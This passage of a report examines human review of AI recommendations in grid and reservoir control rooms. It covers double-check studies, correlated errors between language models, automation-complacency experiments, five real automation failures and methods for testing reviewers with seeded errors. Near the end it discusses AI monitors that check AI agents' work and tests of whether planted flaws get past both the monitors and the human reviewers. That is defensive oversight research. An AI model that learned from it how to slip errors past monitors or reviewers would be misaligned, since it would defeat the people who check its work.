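Overall, the double check missed 22.3 percent of errors, almost exactly the 22.5 percent that the nuclear formula predicts for high dependence. The match may be a coincidence, because the result combines two effects. Experienced nurses' miss rate was close to what it would be if the two checkers' misses were unrelated. Early-career nurses seemed to do slightly worse with a double check than alone, although that difference could be chance. Lower effort can make two people do worse than one, which dependence alone can't. As the first of two checkers, these nurses may have tried less hard because they knew that a colleague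 would look next. They detected 26 percent more errors when working alone.

Other hospital studies have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) was one of the better studies it reviewed. According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, two nurses in that trial were clearly better than one at noticing the wrong vial, but their advantage was smaller for a dose miscalculated from the patient's weight. In a control room, a second person may similarly be better at spotting a wrong breaker number than a flawed assumption in a switching plan.

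ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports a randomised trial in which cross-checking between emergency doctors also reduced medical errors. These doctors often treat patients alone and have to decide quickly with incomplete information. Judging a recommended release is more like their work than like reading a label, so the result is encouraging for utilities.

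### Making the second check more independent

The most direct step is to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. At a dam, a second engineer could estimate how much water to release before seeing the AI's recommendation or the duty engineer's note. The software can enforce this by hiding both until the second engineer saves an estimate.

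Two people who follow this procedure can still make the same mistake if they use the same data. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly and then miscalibrates several sensors with it. Similarly, reviewers who relied on the grid model would all miss the unrecorded outage on line D, so one of them should use a source outside the model, such as a call to the maintenance crew.

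A second reviewer with different training may also help, though none of these experiments tested this directly. The Wivenhoe engineers had drafted the manual they were applying, so a colleague from the same group would probably have read it the same way. A hydrologist and a gate operator are more likely to question different things. The second reviewer still has to know enough to find an error, and early-career nurses gained nothing measurable from a double check.

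There is stronger evidence for giving the second reviewer a specific duty. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors. Nurses caught 15 percent of wrong-patient errors when the checklist didn't mention the patient's identity, and 80 percent when it prompted them to verify it. "Confirm from the meter that line D is in service" is therefore a better instruction than "review the plan". But a checklist directs attention to known problems, so the reviewer also needs time to look for others.

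If a rule requires only two signatures, reviewers may sign without really checking. In a study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse explained why repeating the whole check seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A water manager could easily feel the same about a recommended release that has stayed the same for three days, even though the forecast behind it has changed.

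### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could review every recommendation in seconds without getting bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

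Those tests used general language models and did not include river forecasts or switching plans. Newer models have also replaced many of the models tested. The results still give good reason not to treat two vendors' products as independent. For example, two flood models trained on data from the same river gauges could both underestimate a flood larger than any in the record.

A checker that works differently from the AI is more promising. FHNN and the Weather Service's official forecasts were each more accurate at different lead times, so a large gap between them would be a useful warning. The full AC calculation already provides this kind of check for switching plans. For language-model assistants, a fixed rule could confirm that the data in an answer match the date and type the operator asked for. But if a simulation uses the same incorrect list of outages as the AI, it won't catch the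 resulting error in the plan.

A utility can measure how much the two systems' errors overlap by giving both systems past cases and counting how often the checker accepts the first system's errors. The checker's overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because the checker could be right 95 percent of the time and still miss most of those errors.

People may also look less carefully once a machine has checked. The main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds and missed five defects in the last. Students who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

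The students with the robot still uncovered almost the whole of each board and took their time, so the researchers suspect they looked without paying as much attention. A log of which screens an operator opened, and for how long, might not reveal this reduced attention. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues warn of a similar effect when people mindlessly follow AI recommendations. In the *Idle Minds* experiments, AI's effect on people's effort varied.

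Even so, the combination can be much better than a person alone. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects, so with the students' 3.3 of the remaining five, the team would find about 94. Students working alone would find about 81 if they did as well on the other defects as on those five. The experimenters set the robot's accuracy, so a real system might help less. An AI checker is therefore worth considering alongside human review, but the evidence doesn't support using it to replace the person.

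### Weighing the gain against the cost

The independent double check in the 2026 trial took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, one operator's review took 10 of the 15 minutes available, so another five would leave no margin. The recommended dam release left 28 hours to spare, enough for a second engineer to repeat the analysis properly.

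Double checks can also take a lot of time. An older study quoted in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, or one error avoided for about every 1,160 medicines. At 6.4 minutes per check, the average in the children's hospital, avoiding one error would take roughly 124 hours of checking, which only a serious decision would justify.

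Extra reviewers reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 3 percent of the good ones. The first reviewer misses 50 errors, and the second catches 45 of these. But the second also rejects about 276 good recommendations that the first had accepted, or about six for each extra error caught. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so that the second catches only 22 or 23 of the 50, the ratio rises to about twelve. When the two reviewers disagree, they should therefore compare their evidence rather than automatically cancel the action.

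The effect of shared responsibility is harder to quantify. In Skitka's study of people working alone, those who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors, so sharing responsibility even with a machine can have this effect. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which social loafing cuts each person's reliability by about 15 percent with every person added. In that calculation, two or three people still do better than one, but a larger team eventually does worse.

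For most AI recommendations, one well-prepared reviewer with independent data is probably a better use of staff than two who share a screen. A second reviewer makes sense for a few serious decisions that allow hours for review, such as a large release before a storm or a plan to split a substation the next day. The utility should record each reviewer's answer separately, tell both that it will review their individual results, and name the person who makes the decision when they disagree.

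## When automation failed in real water and power operations

In an experiment, researchers can count the errors people miss because they planted them, but an error in a real control room usually becomes public only after an accident, when investigators reconstruct what each person saw. Five events between 2003 and 2021 are documented well enough for at least a partial reconstruction: two American blackouts, an overflowing reservoir, a dam gate that opened without warning, and a dangerous setting at a water plant.

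All five events involved conventional automation, such as alarm software, level sensors and gate controls. None of the published accounts mentions a machine-learning model. The events show how operators lose track of what automated systems are doing, but not how often AI advice is wrong.

In some cases, a person saw a wrong output and accepted it. In others, a tool had stopped working and the people relying on it didn't know. Sometimes the automation controlled the equipment directly and gave nobody an output to review. These failures need different remedies, because a more careful reviewer helps only when there is an output to check.

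### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, according to the *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and the Midwest ISO (MISO) oversaw the wider region as reliability coordinator. A joint US-Canadian task force found that both had lost the use of important software well before the blackout.

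| Time | Software | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's grid model stops giving usable results | |
| 13:07 | An analyst gets a good result by hand but forgets to restart the automatic runs | |
| 13:31 | | A large power station near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:02 | | A line in southern Ohio trips, and MISO's model still shows it in service |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop soon after this time | |
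| 14:54 | The backup server for the alarms fails | |
| 15:05 | | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines |
| 15:32 | | It loses the second |
| 15:41 | MISO's analysis works again | It loses the third |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells IT staff that the screens aren't updating | |
| 16:06 | | The loss of another major line starts the uncontrolled cascade |

MISO's trouble began when its model showed a line as in service that was actually out. To find the fault, the analyst switched off the model's automatic runs, which normally happened every five minutes. He corrected the model but went to lunch without switching the runs back on. When someone noticed at about 14:40, the model failed again because the southern Ohio line had since tripped. The model had no record of that outage, as with line D in the earlier example. An engineer suspected the line, but an operator mistakenly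 told him it was in service. MISO did not phone the neighbouring coordinator until about 20 minutes later, and the call confirmed that the line was out.

At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled while the rest of the system kept collecting valid data. Operators could have found the lost lines by searching the individual displays, but operators depend on alarms to know which display to open, and nothing warned them that the alarms had failed. The failing servers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw its programs running. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

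The operators had other clues, including some charts on the control room wall that had gone flat. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation and got the same answer. A minute later, AEP decided to treat some of its own correct readings as a fluke. AEP had become less confident in good evidence because FirstEnergy's alarms were silent, so the two companies' reviews were not independent.

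All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, and the first was carrying only 44 percent of its limit. A simulation of line loading would not have predicted these failures, but it would have shown the danger after the first one. The task force calculated that, with that line out, losing one more line or a nuclear plant would overload other lines beyond their emergency limits. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis and ran none that afternoon.

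An hour passed between the loss of the first line and the start of the cascade, so a person had time to act. By about 15:46, when people at several companies had begun to grasp the danger, the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

MISO also relied on a wrong output. Its monitor for key groups of lines still showed the first line FirstEnergy lost as working, so it gave no warning of the effects of losing the second.

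The task force called for mandatory reliability standards with government oversight, and for better operator training and certification (ACHR News, 2004). NERC's standards are now mandatory, and its 30-minute assessment rule directly addresses the gap at FirstEnergy.

An AI tool that shows a message only when it finds a problem would have the same weakness as FirstEnergy's alarms. A blank screen could mean that the grid is secure or that the model stopped an hour ago. The tool should show the time of its last successful run and set off a separate alarm when a run is late. After a repair, IT staff should ask the operator to confirm that the tool works before closing the job.

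### The Taum Sauk overflow of December 2005

At the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri, the owner, AmerenUE, pumped water at night into a reservoir on top of a ridge and let it run back down through turbines when it wanted electricity. On 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall around the rim, washed away the rock behind it and broke through. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed a house in the state park below and caught motorists on a nearby road.

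FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) traces the overflow to sensors that had moved. The sensors, which measured water depth from pressure, hung inside long plastic pipes along the reservoir's inner slope. When the pipes' fastenings came loose, the pipes bowed and lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors read too low, and the pumps kept running.

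| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | AmerenUE installs a liner and new sensors, then begins filling to within one foot of the wall's lowest point instead of two |
| 25 September 2005 | Waves wash over the wall when the water is about 0.4 feet below the top |
| 27 September | Staff correct the readings by 0.4 feet |
| 3–4 October | Staff find the pipes loose and set the pumps to stop two feet lower |
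| 11 December | Two pumps run for 20 minutes, and the indicated level rises 0.17 feet instead of nearly 3 |
| 13 December, 11:20 p.m. | The indicated level falls 1.5 feet in one minute as the reservoir fills |
| 14 December, 5:15 a.m. | Pumping stops, and the wall gives way at about the same time |

AmerenUE's staff found the sensor error ten weeks before the breach and added a two-foot margin to compensate, without repairing the fault. A fixed margin is safe only if the error stays the same size, and the loose pipes could keep moving. On the morning of the breach, the sensors indicated 1,593.7 feet when the water was at about 1,597.7 feet, so the error had grown to four feet.

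Two backup sensors should have stopped the pumps if the water rose too high. FERC found that the lower one was about five inches above the lowest part of the wall, so the reservoir would overflow before either sensor got wet. The program originally stopped the pumps if either sensor touched water, but someone had changed it to require both to touch water for 60 seconds.

Staff made the backup sensors harder to set off because the sensors had caused several false shutdowns, apparently due to waves. With a ten-second delay and only one sensor required, the pumps would have stopped earlier, and at least 3.6 inches less water would have overflowed.

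FERC also found that a misspelled name in the program for one of the two pumps prevented that pump from ever receiving the backup signal. This made no difference that morning because the pump was already off. No one had caught the mistake because AmerenUE had no formal procedure for testing changes to the program, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

The *Southeast Missourian* reported that nobody was on site during the nightly filling to make sure the reservoir didn't overflow. The control system recorded the strange readings of 11 and 13 December and displayed how fast the level was changing, but it had no alarm for an implausible rate of change. FERC suggests that such an alarm might have led an operator to investigate.

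The level readings would have been simple to check. Near the top of the reservoir, two pumps normally raised the water by a foot in seven or eight minutes, so anyone who knew how long the pumps had run could estimate the level without the sensors. The pipe to the turbines also had a separate pressure sensor. After the breach, AmerenUE compared its readings with those from the reservoir's sensors and found that the gap between them had widened on 2 December and again on 13 December.

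Financial incentives may have discouraged people from leaving a bigger margin. According to the *Southeast Missourian*, Ameren filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water could be sold as electricity. The plant's superintendent told investigators that he felt pressure from his bosses after he ordered the water level lowered slightly that October.

A learned model would have offered little protection if it took its water level from the same sensors. It might have flagged the sudden drop as unusual, but a model that recommended when to stop pumping would have used a level four feet too low.

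### The blackout of September 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a series of failures over 11 minutes cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico, according to FERC and NERC's *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). It started when a 500-kilovolt line tripped during maintenance. The power shifted onto lower-voltage lines, according to Mirheydar's *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (2012). Voltages dropped, equipment overloaded, and lines and generators disconnected one after another. Some customers had no power for 12 hours.

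Contingency analysis is meant to prevent cascades like this one. Since the loss of one line was enough to start it, the grid was already insecure, and the operators either didn't know this or hadn't acted on it.

The Troutman Energy Report (2012) lists the investigators' findings, which explain much of this. The grid operators hadn't updated the neighbouring networks in the models they used to study the next day, and they couldn't see those networks in real time. A contingency analysis that leaves out part of a neighbour's grid can't show an overload there, or how that overload would affect the operator's own lines. Operators also hadn't consistently recognised the effect that lines below 100 kilovolts could have on the main grid, and the power moved onto those lines.

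People could review little during the 11 minutes because the grid was changing too fast for the analysis tools, as it did in the Iberian blackout. Automatic schemes disconnected customers and separated parts of the network. The investigators found that nobody had properly studied how the special protection systems would work together. People could have questioned the day's model the evening before, or checked that morning whether the analysis left out neighbouring networks.

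The investigation produced 27 recommendations for preventing a repeat in the West, according to the *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* from WECC, the regional body that works on the reliability of the western grid. After the 2011 outage, the most useful question for an operator reviewing an AI's switching plan is where the model's map of the grid ends and how old the information is beyond that point.

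### The gate at Cleveland Dam

Cleveland Dam holds back part of the drinking water for the Vancouver area in Canada. On 1 October 2020, at about 2 p.m., its spillway gate lowered during scheduled maintenance and released a torrent into the Capilano River. Daily Hive (2020) reported that someone then raised the gate manually.

People were fishing, walking and picnicking downstream. The water reached them within minutes, and there was no public warning. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials reports that the water swept at least five people down the river. One died, and searchers never recovered the body of a second.

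The dam's owner, Metro Vancouver, said that the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system, and took responsibility for it. That finding comes from the owner's investigation of its own dam, and it leaves out what the programming mistake was, who had tested the program, and what the staff on site could see as the gate began to move.

The gate moved unexpectedly, so it seems nobody approved the movement. The people who wrote and tested the program could have caught the error before anyone connected the program to the gate. A conventional safeguard, such as a fixed limit on how far the gate may open without a person's confirmation, could also have reduced the damage.

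CTV News reported that the Cleveland Dam failure was related to a computerised system that had caused several uncontrolled releases in the early 2000s. It also documented releases going back to the 1970s that had stranded fishermen or swept people away. Metro Vancouver had added cameras and warning signs but decided against a warning system because of technical difficulties, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*.

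After the deaths, Metro Vancouver said it would increase monitoring downstream and look into a better public warning system. In 2023, it also launched a safety website for visitors to the river, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates*. These measures protect people after a gate opens by mistake, but they don't prevent a programming error from opening it.

### The disputed alarm at Oldsmar

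On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly watched the cursor on his screen move by itself. It raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Treatment plants use lye to control acidity, but at that concentration it could burn or kill. The operator changed the setting back at once.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) treats this as an attack by someone who had got into the plant's remote-access software. The operator had noticed a smaller cursor movement at 8 a.m. but was not concerned, because supervisors often used the same software to check the plant from home. The change to the lye came at 1:30 p.m. Staff then switched off remote access and called the authorities.

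The cause is now in doubt. Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time, has called the incident a "non-event" caused by user error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). ABC Action News reported that the FBI also disputes that there was an attack. Idaho National Laboratory's account can't settle the matter because it was based on public reports and published before this dispute.

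In either version, someone noticed a dangerous setting and reversed it before it did harm. This is the only one of the five events in which someone clearly caught the problem, but it was easy to catch because the new value was 111 times the old one and the operator saw it change. He might well have missed a gradual rise from 100 to 130 while looking at another screen.

He also had plenty of time. Plant officials said the lye would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the water supply, and other alarms were in place. The software accepted such an extreme number partly because operators needed a wide range of settings to treat the plant's slightly salty groundwater, whose chemistry varies. A tighter limit that staff could override with a second confirmation would have stopped the change, whatever its cause.

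Two years later, people still disagreed about whether an intruder or an employee had moved the cursor. According to Idaho National Laboratory, staff shared usernames and passwords, which made it hard to tell one user from another. An AI agent that changed settings through an operator's account instead of its own could cause the same confusion.

### Counting the failures

An event can involve more than one kind of failure, and placing it takes some judgement.

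| Event | Someone accepted a wrong output | People didn't know a tool had stopped | Nobody stood between automation and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Yes, at MISO | Yes, the main failure | No |
| Taum Sauk | No | Yes, the backup shutdown | Yes, the main failure |
| 2011 blackout | Probably, from incomplete models | No evidence | Yes, in the protection schemes |
| Cleveland Dam | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, the main failure |
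| Oldsmar | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

The 2011 blackout is the hardest to classify because the main findings concern organisations working with incomplete models, not a single operator looking at a wrong result. At Taum Sauk, staff recognised the sensor error, tried to allow for it and went on using the faulty sensors. This could arguably count as accepting a wrong output, but the staff did not believe the reading.

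By this count, no event was caused mainly by an operator following a specific piece of wrong advice, which is what most laboratory studies of automation bias measure. Only training reviewers to question recommendations would have left a utility poorly prepared for most of these events. The utility would also have needed alarms to warn staff when a tool stops, and tests of every program that can move equipment by itself.

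That conclusion depends on the technology of the time, which mostly displayed measurements or carried out fixed rules and gave operators few recommendations to accept. As utilities add tools that propose releases and switching plans, operators will have more chances to follow wrong advice. The other failures will continue because the new tools depend on the same kinds of servers and sensors.

### Looking for a case with a learned model

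There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2024 to 2026 that records both a machine-learning model's wrong advice to a water or power operator during live operations and what the operator did next. Machine-learning forecasts are wrong to some degree every day, but an ordinary forecast error doesn't count as such a case without an identifiable recommendation, a decision and a result.

The closest evidence comes from tests outside any working control room, in which ACAT and the assistant for a simulated Greek grid gave bad advice.

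The lack of cases is weak evidence that these tools are safe. Few utilities use language-model assistants in control rooms, and those that do began recently. Learned forecasts are more common, but an operator usually weighs a forecast against other information. If the operator's decision turns out badly, the log records the order but may not include the forecast.

Mistakes can be even harder to see from outside where software acts directly, as in K-water's plants. The software may correct a wrong dose after a later measurement, before anyone notices. This is how the system should work, but it leaves no public record of the error.

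Public reporting would help, but utilities have little reason to disclose embarrassing mistakes that did no harm. Even SB 833 no longer includes its proposed system for reporting AI incidents.

An investigation would also be harder with a learned model. At Taum Sauk, FERC could read the control program and find a misspelled name, but a neural network has no equivalent line to find. Investigators would need the exact version of the model and the data it received to rerun it with small changes and see what had produced the bad advice. If the utility had since retrained the model without keeping a copy, they might never find the cause.

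### What the accident record leaves out

Regulators investigate disasters but rarely publish accounts of ordinary shifts in which someone noticed a bad reading and fixed it. Accident reports therefore contain many errors that operators missed and very few that they caught, however good the operators are.

Nobody can work out from accidents alone how often operators catch automation errors. Suppose operators face 1,000 errors in a year and catch 950, and five of the 50 they miss cause accidents. The public record then shows five missed errors and no catches, although the operators caught 95 percent. The record would look the same if they had caught only 500 and five of the 500 they missed had caused accidents.

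Oldsmar became famous because officials announced it as an attack. ABC Action News quotes Braithwaite as saying that the employee first reported it as a non-event. If everyone had thought it was a mistake with the mouse, the operator's correction would probably have stayed in the plant's log, and the public might not have learned about the plant's safeguards either. CyberScoop reports that officials announced the scare and the safety systems that would have prevented real harm at the same press conference.

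Warnings that did not lead to an effective fix tend to become public only after a disaster. The blackout made it widely known that FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before. Waves had gone over the wall at Taum Sauk in September, and Cleveland Dam had a history of uncontrolled releases. Other utilities may have had similar warnings, repaired the fault properly and never appeared in any report. Comparing those cases with the five events would show which repairs work, but the utilities' records are mostly private.

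Hindsight also makes errors look easier to catch than they were. An investigator knows which phone call mattered, but FirstEnergy's operators were handling many calls on a busy summer afternoon. Sensor readings at Taum Sauk could vary by 0.58 feet even when the sensors were working properly, so a small jump meant little by itself. The 1.5-foot drop on 13 December was well outside that range, but someone had to be watching the readings late at night to notice it.

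The evidence is also better for some events than for others. Government investigators reconstructed the two blackouts and the Taum Sauk overflow, with access to recordings and operating data. The main finding on Cleveland Dam comes from its owner, and even the basic cause of the Oldsmar event is uncertain. Severe accidents get the best investigations, so rare disasters are better documented than the small errors that reviewers meet every week.

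A utility can fill part of this gap with records from its own control room. When operators catch an error, they could write a short log entry on how they noticed it, how long it had gone undetected and what it would have caused. Operators will write these entries honestly only if managers don't use them to assign blame. Even then, the log won't include errors that nobody noticed.

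## Testing whether the review works, and when to stop using the AI

To find the errors that operators miss, a utility has to record every AI recommendation, including the ones nobody questioned, and compare each decision with its outcome. Real errors are usually too rare to measure how well reviewers catch them, so the utility also needs seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that staff deliberately insert in a simulator or a safe test.

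### What to record for each recommendation

The examples below are for a recommended reservoir release.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gauge readings, inflow forecast and planned releases at 6 a.m. | Rerunning the model after a bad decision |
| Model version | Version 3.2, installed on 4 November | Separating results before and after an update |
| Advice | Release 6,000 acre-feet over three days | Comparing the advice with the decision |
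| Reviewer's own view | 5,000 to 7,000 acre-feet, saved before opening the advice | Finding out whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind |
| Decision | Release 6,000 acre-feet over two days | Counting partial changes as well as refusals |
| Reason | "Water must pass the town before the storm" | Telling a real check from a habit |
| Time taken | 40 minutes | Finding approvals too fast to include a check |
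| Outcome | Actual inflow and lake level over the next five days | Judging whether the advice was right |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. At a dam, an auditor could pick 20 approvals at random each quarter and repeat the checks using the saved inputs.

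The outcome is the hardest item to record because nobody sees what a rejected recommendation would have done. An inflow forecast is easy to check because the water arrives whatever the manager decides. For a rejected switching plan, an engineer can rerun the simulation with the flows the meters later recorded to estimate its effect.

A sensible recommendation can also turn out badly by chance, so the utility should define "wrong" before anyone looks at the results. A recommended release might count as wrong if two engineers with the same information, and no knowledge of the outcome, would both have refused it.

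### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. People override software for many reasons, as the British and Californian grid records show.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 (2 percent) are wrong and 980 are good. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60 percent stops 12 of the errors and lets 8 through. If the same reviewer has a false rejection rate of 5 percent, they also reject 49 good recommendations. That makes 61 overrides, a rate of 6.1 percent, and about four out of five of them are mistakes. A reviewer with a very different catch rate could have the same override rate.

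| Reviewer | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Good recommendations refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error but is often too suspicious | 20 | 0 | 41 | 6.1% |
| The reviewer in the example | 12 | 8 | 49 | 6.1% |
| Refuses 61 recommendations at random | About 1 | About 19 | About 60 | 6.1% |

High agreement is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who accepts 98 percent of this AI's advice might have found all 20 errors or none. If the AI were much more accurate, even a perfect reviewer would rarely reject its advice.

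The override rate becomes more useful once the utility knows how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing the two figures. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and reviewers override only 0.5 percent of its advice, they can't have caught more than a quarter of its errors. They may have caught none, because the comparison doesn't show whether the advice they overrode was wrong.

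*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that researchers who study airport screening sort each decision into one of four outcomes, according to whether a threat was present and whether the screener reported one. A utility needs the same four counts, because a reviewer can catch more errors just by refusing more recommendations. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such decisions, the reviewer in the example could catch about 85 percent of errors by refusing 20 percent of good advice, but with the same skill would catch only about 33 percent by refusing 1 percent of good advice. A manager who rewards only a high catch rate may therefore lead reviewers to refuse more advice without getting better at recognizing errors.

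### When review is worth its cost

With the harm of each kind of mistake and the cost of delay added to the earlier formula for comparing a reviewer with the AI alone, review is worthwhile when:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × R + D

As before, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false rejection rate. *H* is the average harm that a caught error would have done, and *R* is the average harm of rejecting a good recommendation. *D* is the average cost of reviewing one recommendation, including staff time and any loss from acting later. It applies to every review, whether or not the reviewer changes anything.

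If each wrong refusal by the reviewer above costs $1,000 and each review costs $100, then for 1,000 recommendations the wrong refusals cost $49,000 and the reviews $100,000. Review is worthwhile if the 12 errors it catches would have done more than $149,000 of damage in total, or about $12,400 each on average. A bad water release before a flood could easily do that much damage, but a poor instruction to one small battery almost certainly wouldn't.

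If a new version of the AI is wrong only 0.2 percent of the time and the reviewer works as before, the break-even harm rises to about $125,000. The utility should repeat the calculation after each major update. The result may show that reviewers should stop checking small decisions and spend the time on large ones.

An overall catch rate can mislead because a few errors may cause most of the damage. A reviewer who catches 19 trivial errors and misses the one that floods a town has a catch rate of 95 percent, so the utility should calculate the rate separately for serious errors. Catching an error also helps only if the reviewer's alternative is better than the AI's recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the effectiveness of oversight as depending partly on how well the available interventions work, and also considers the risks that people introduce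 by intervening.

### What airports learned from planting false threats

Airport screeners search X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. At many airports, threat image projection adds a stored picture of a threat to some of the images and records whether the screener finds it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) says this is done because people find rare items less often than common ones, and because screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their performance. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

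Screeners in earlier studies found about 80 and 90 percent of these threats, and those at the airport in this study found 88 percent on average. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third appeared to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. A stored object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent of the images of bags. The 88 percent may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since most images look real.

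American airports had trouble keeping their tests running and secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the country's screeners. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports sent in no results from threat image projection, partly because the software didn't work on some new X-ray machines and the tests had been off for long periods as a result.

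TSA also sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor ran these covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local staff. TSA suspected the local tests hadn't stayed secret. One small airport told GAO it struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap shrank after headquarters discussed the results with the airports. A control room is smaller than an airport and everyone knows everyone, so a utility has even more reason to have an outsider plan its tests.

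In 2017, TSA concluded that the false images help keep screeners alert but are a poor basis for designing training, because the system inserts them at random. A utility that wants to know which errors its operators find hard to catch should choose its test errors by type.

### Seeding errors safely

Airports can test screeners during normal work because a false alarm leads to little more than a bag search. A false recommendation in a live control room is much more dangerous, since an operator who believes it might phone a substation before anyone can intervene. Tests with seeded errors should therefore run in a simulator with no connection to real equipment. Staff who take part should have no other duties at the time, and the test leader should end the session if they are needed for a real emergency.

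The operators should know that it is a drill but not which recommendations are wrong, or how many. Someone outside the shift can prepare a mixture such as this:

- a switching plan based on a missing outage, like the one on line D
- an inflow forecast that is too low in every ensemble member
- an old result that the screen presents as new
- a real problem about which the AI gives no warning
- surprising recommendations that are actually good

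The last kind measures false rejections. Without it, an operator could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual. The silent failure case tests for omission errors, which would never show up if operators only had to accept or reject a list of recommendations.

Errors that engineers invent may be easier to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can check for this when reviewers see both kinds:

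ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

If operators miss 40 percent of the AI's own errors and 20 percent of invented ones, the ratio of the two miss rates, ρ, is 2, and a test with only invented errors would underestimate the miss rate for the AI's own errors by half. The most realistic seeded errors are past mistakes by the same AI, replayed with the data from the day each occurred. After a drill, staff should keep its records out of the live log and the AI's training data.

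The share of recommendations that are wrong in a drill also affects the result. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research in which people found a target less often when it appeared in 2 percent of images than when it appeared in 50 percent. A drill in which half the recommendations are wrong will therefore probably overstate the catch rate on an ordinary shift. But if only 2 percent are wrong, operators have to review 3,000 recommendations to see 60 errors. A utility could make one recommendation in ten wrong and treat the measured catch rate as an overestimate.

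Some utilities will use software to filter recommendations before a person sees them, and their tests should cover both steps. If the software flags 80 percent of the errors and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, the two together catch only 48 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of both steps for companies that use AI monitors to check the work of AI agents and have people review what the monitors flag. The test would measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. No AI company has yet published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

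The same paper proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. The wait between flag and review may become much longer when many flags arrive at once. A storm drill could test this by sending an operator 20 recommendations in an hour instead of two.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

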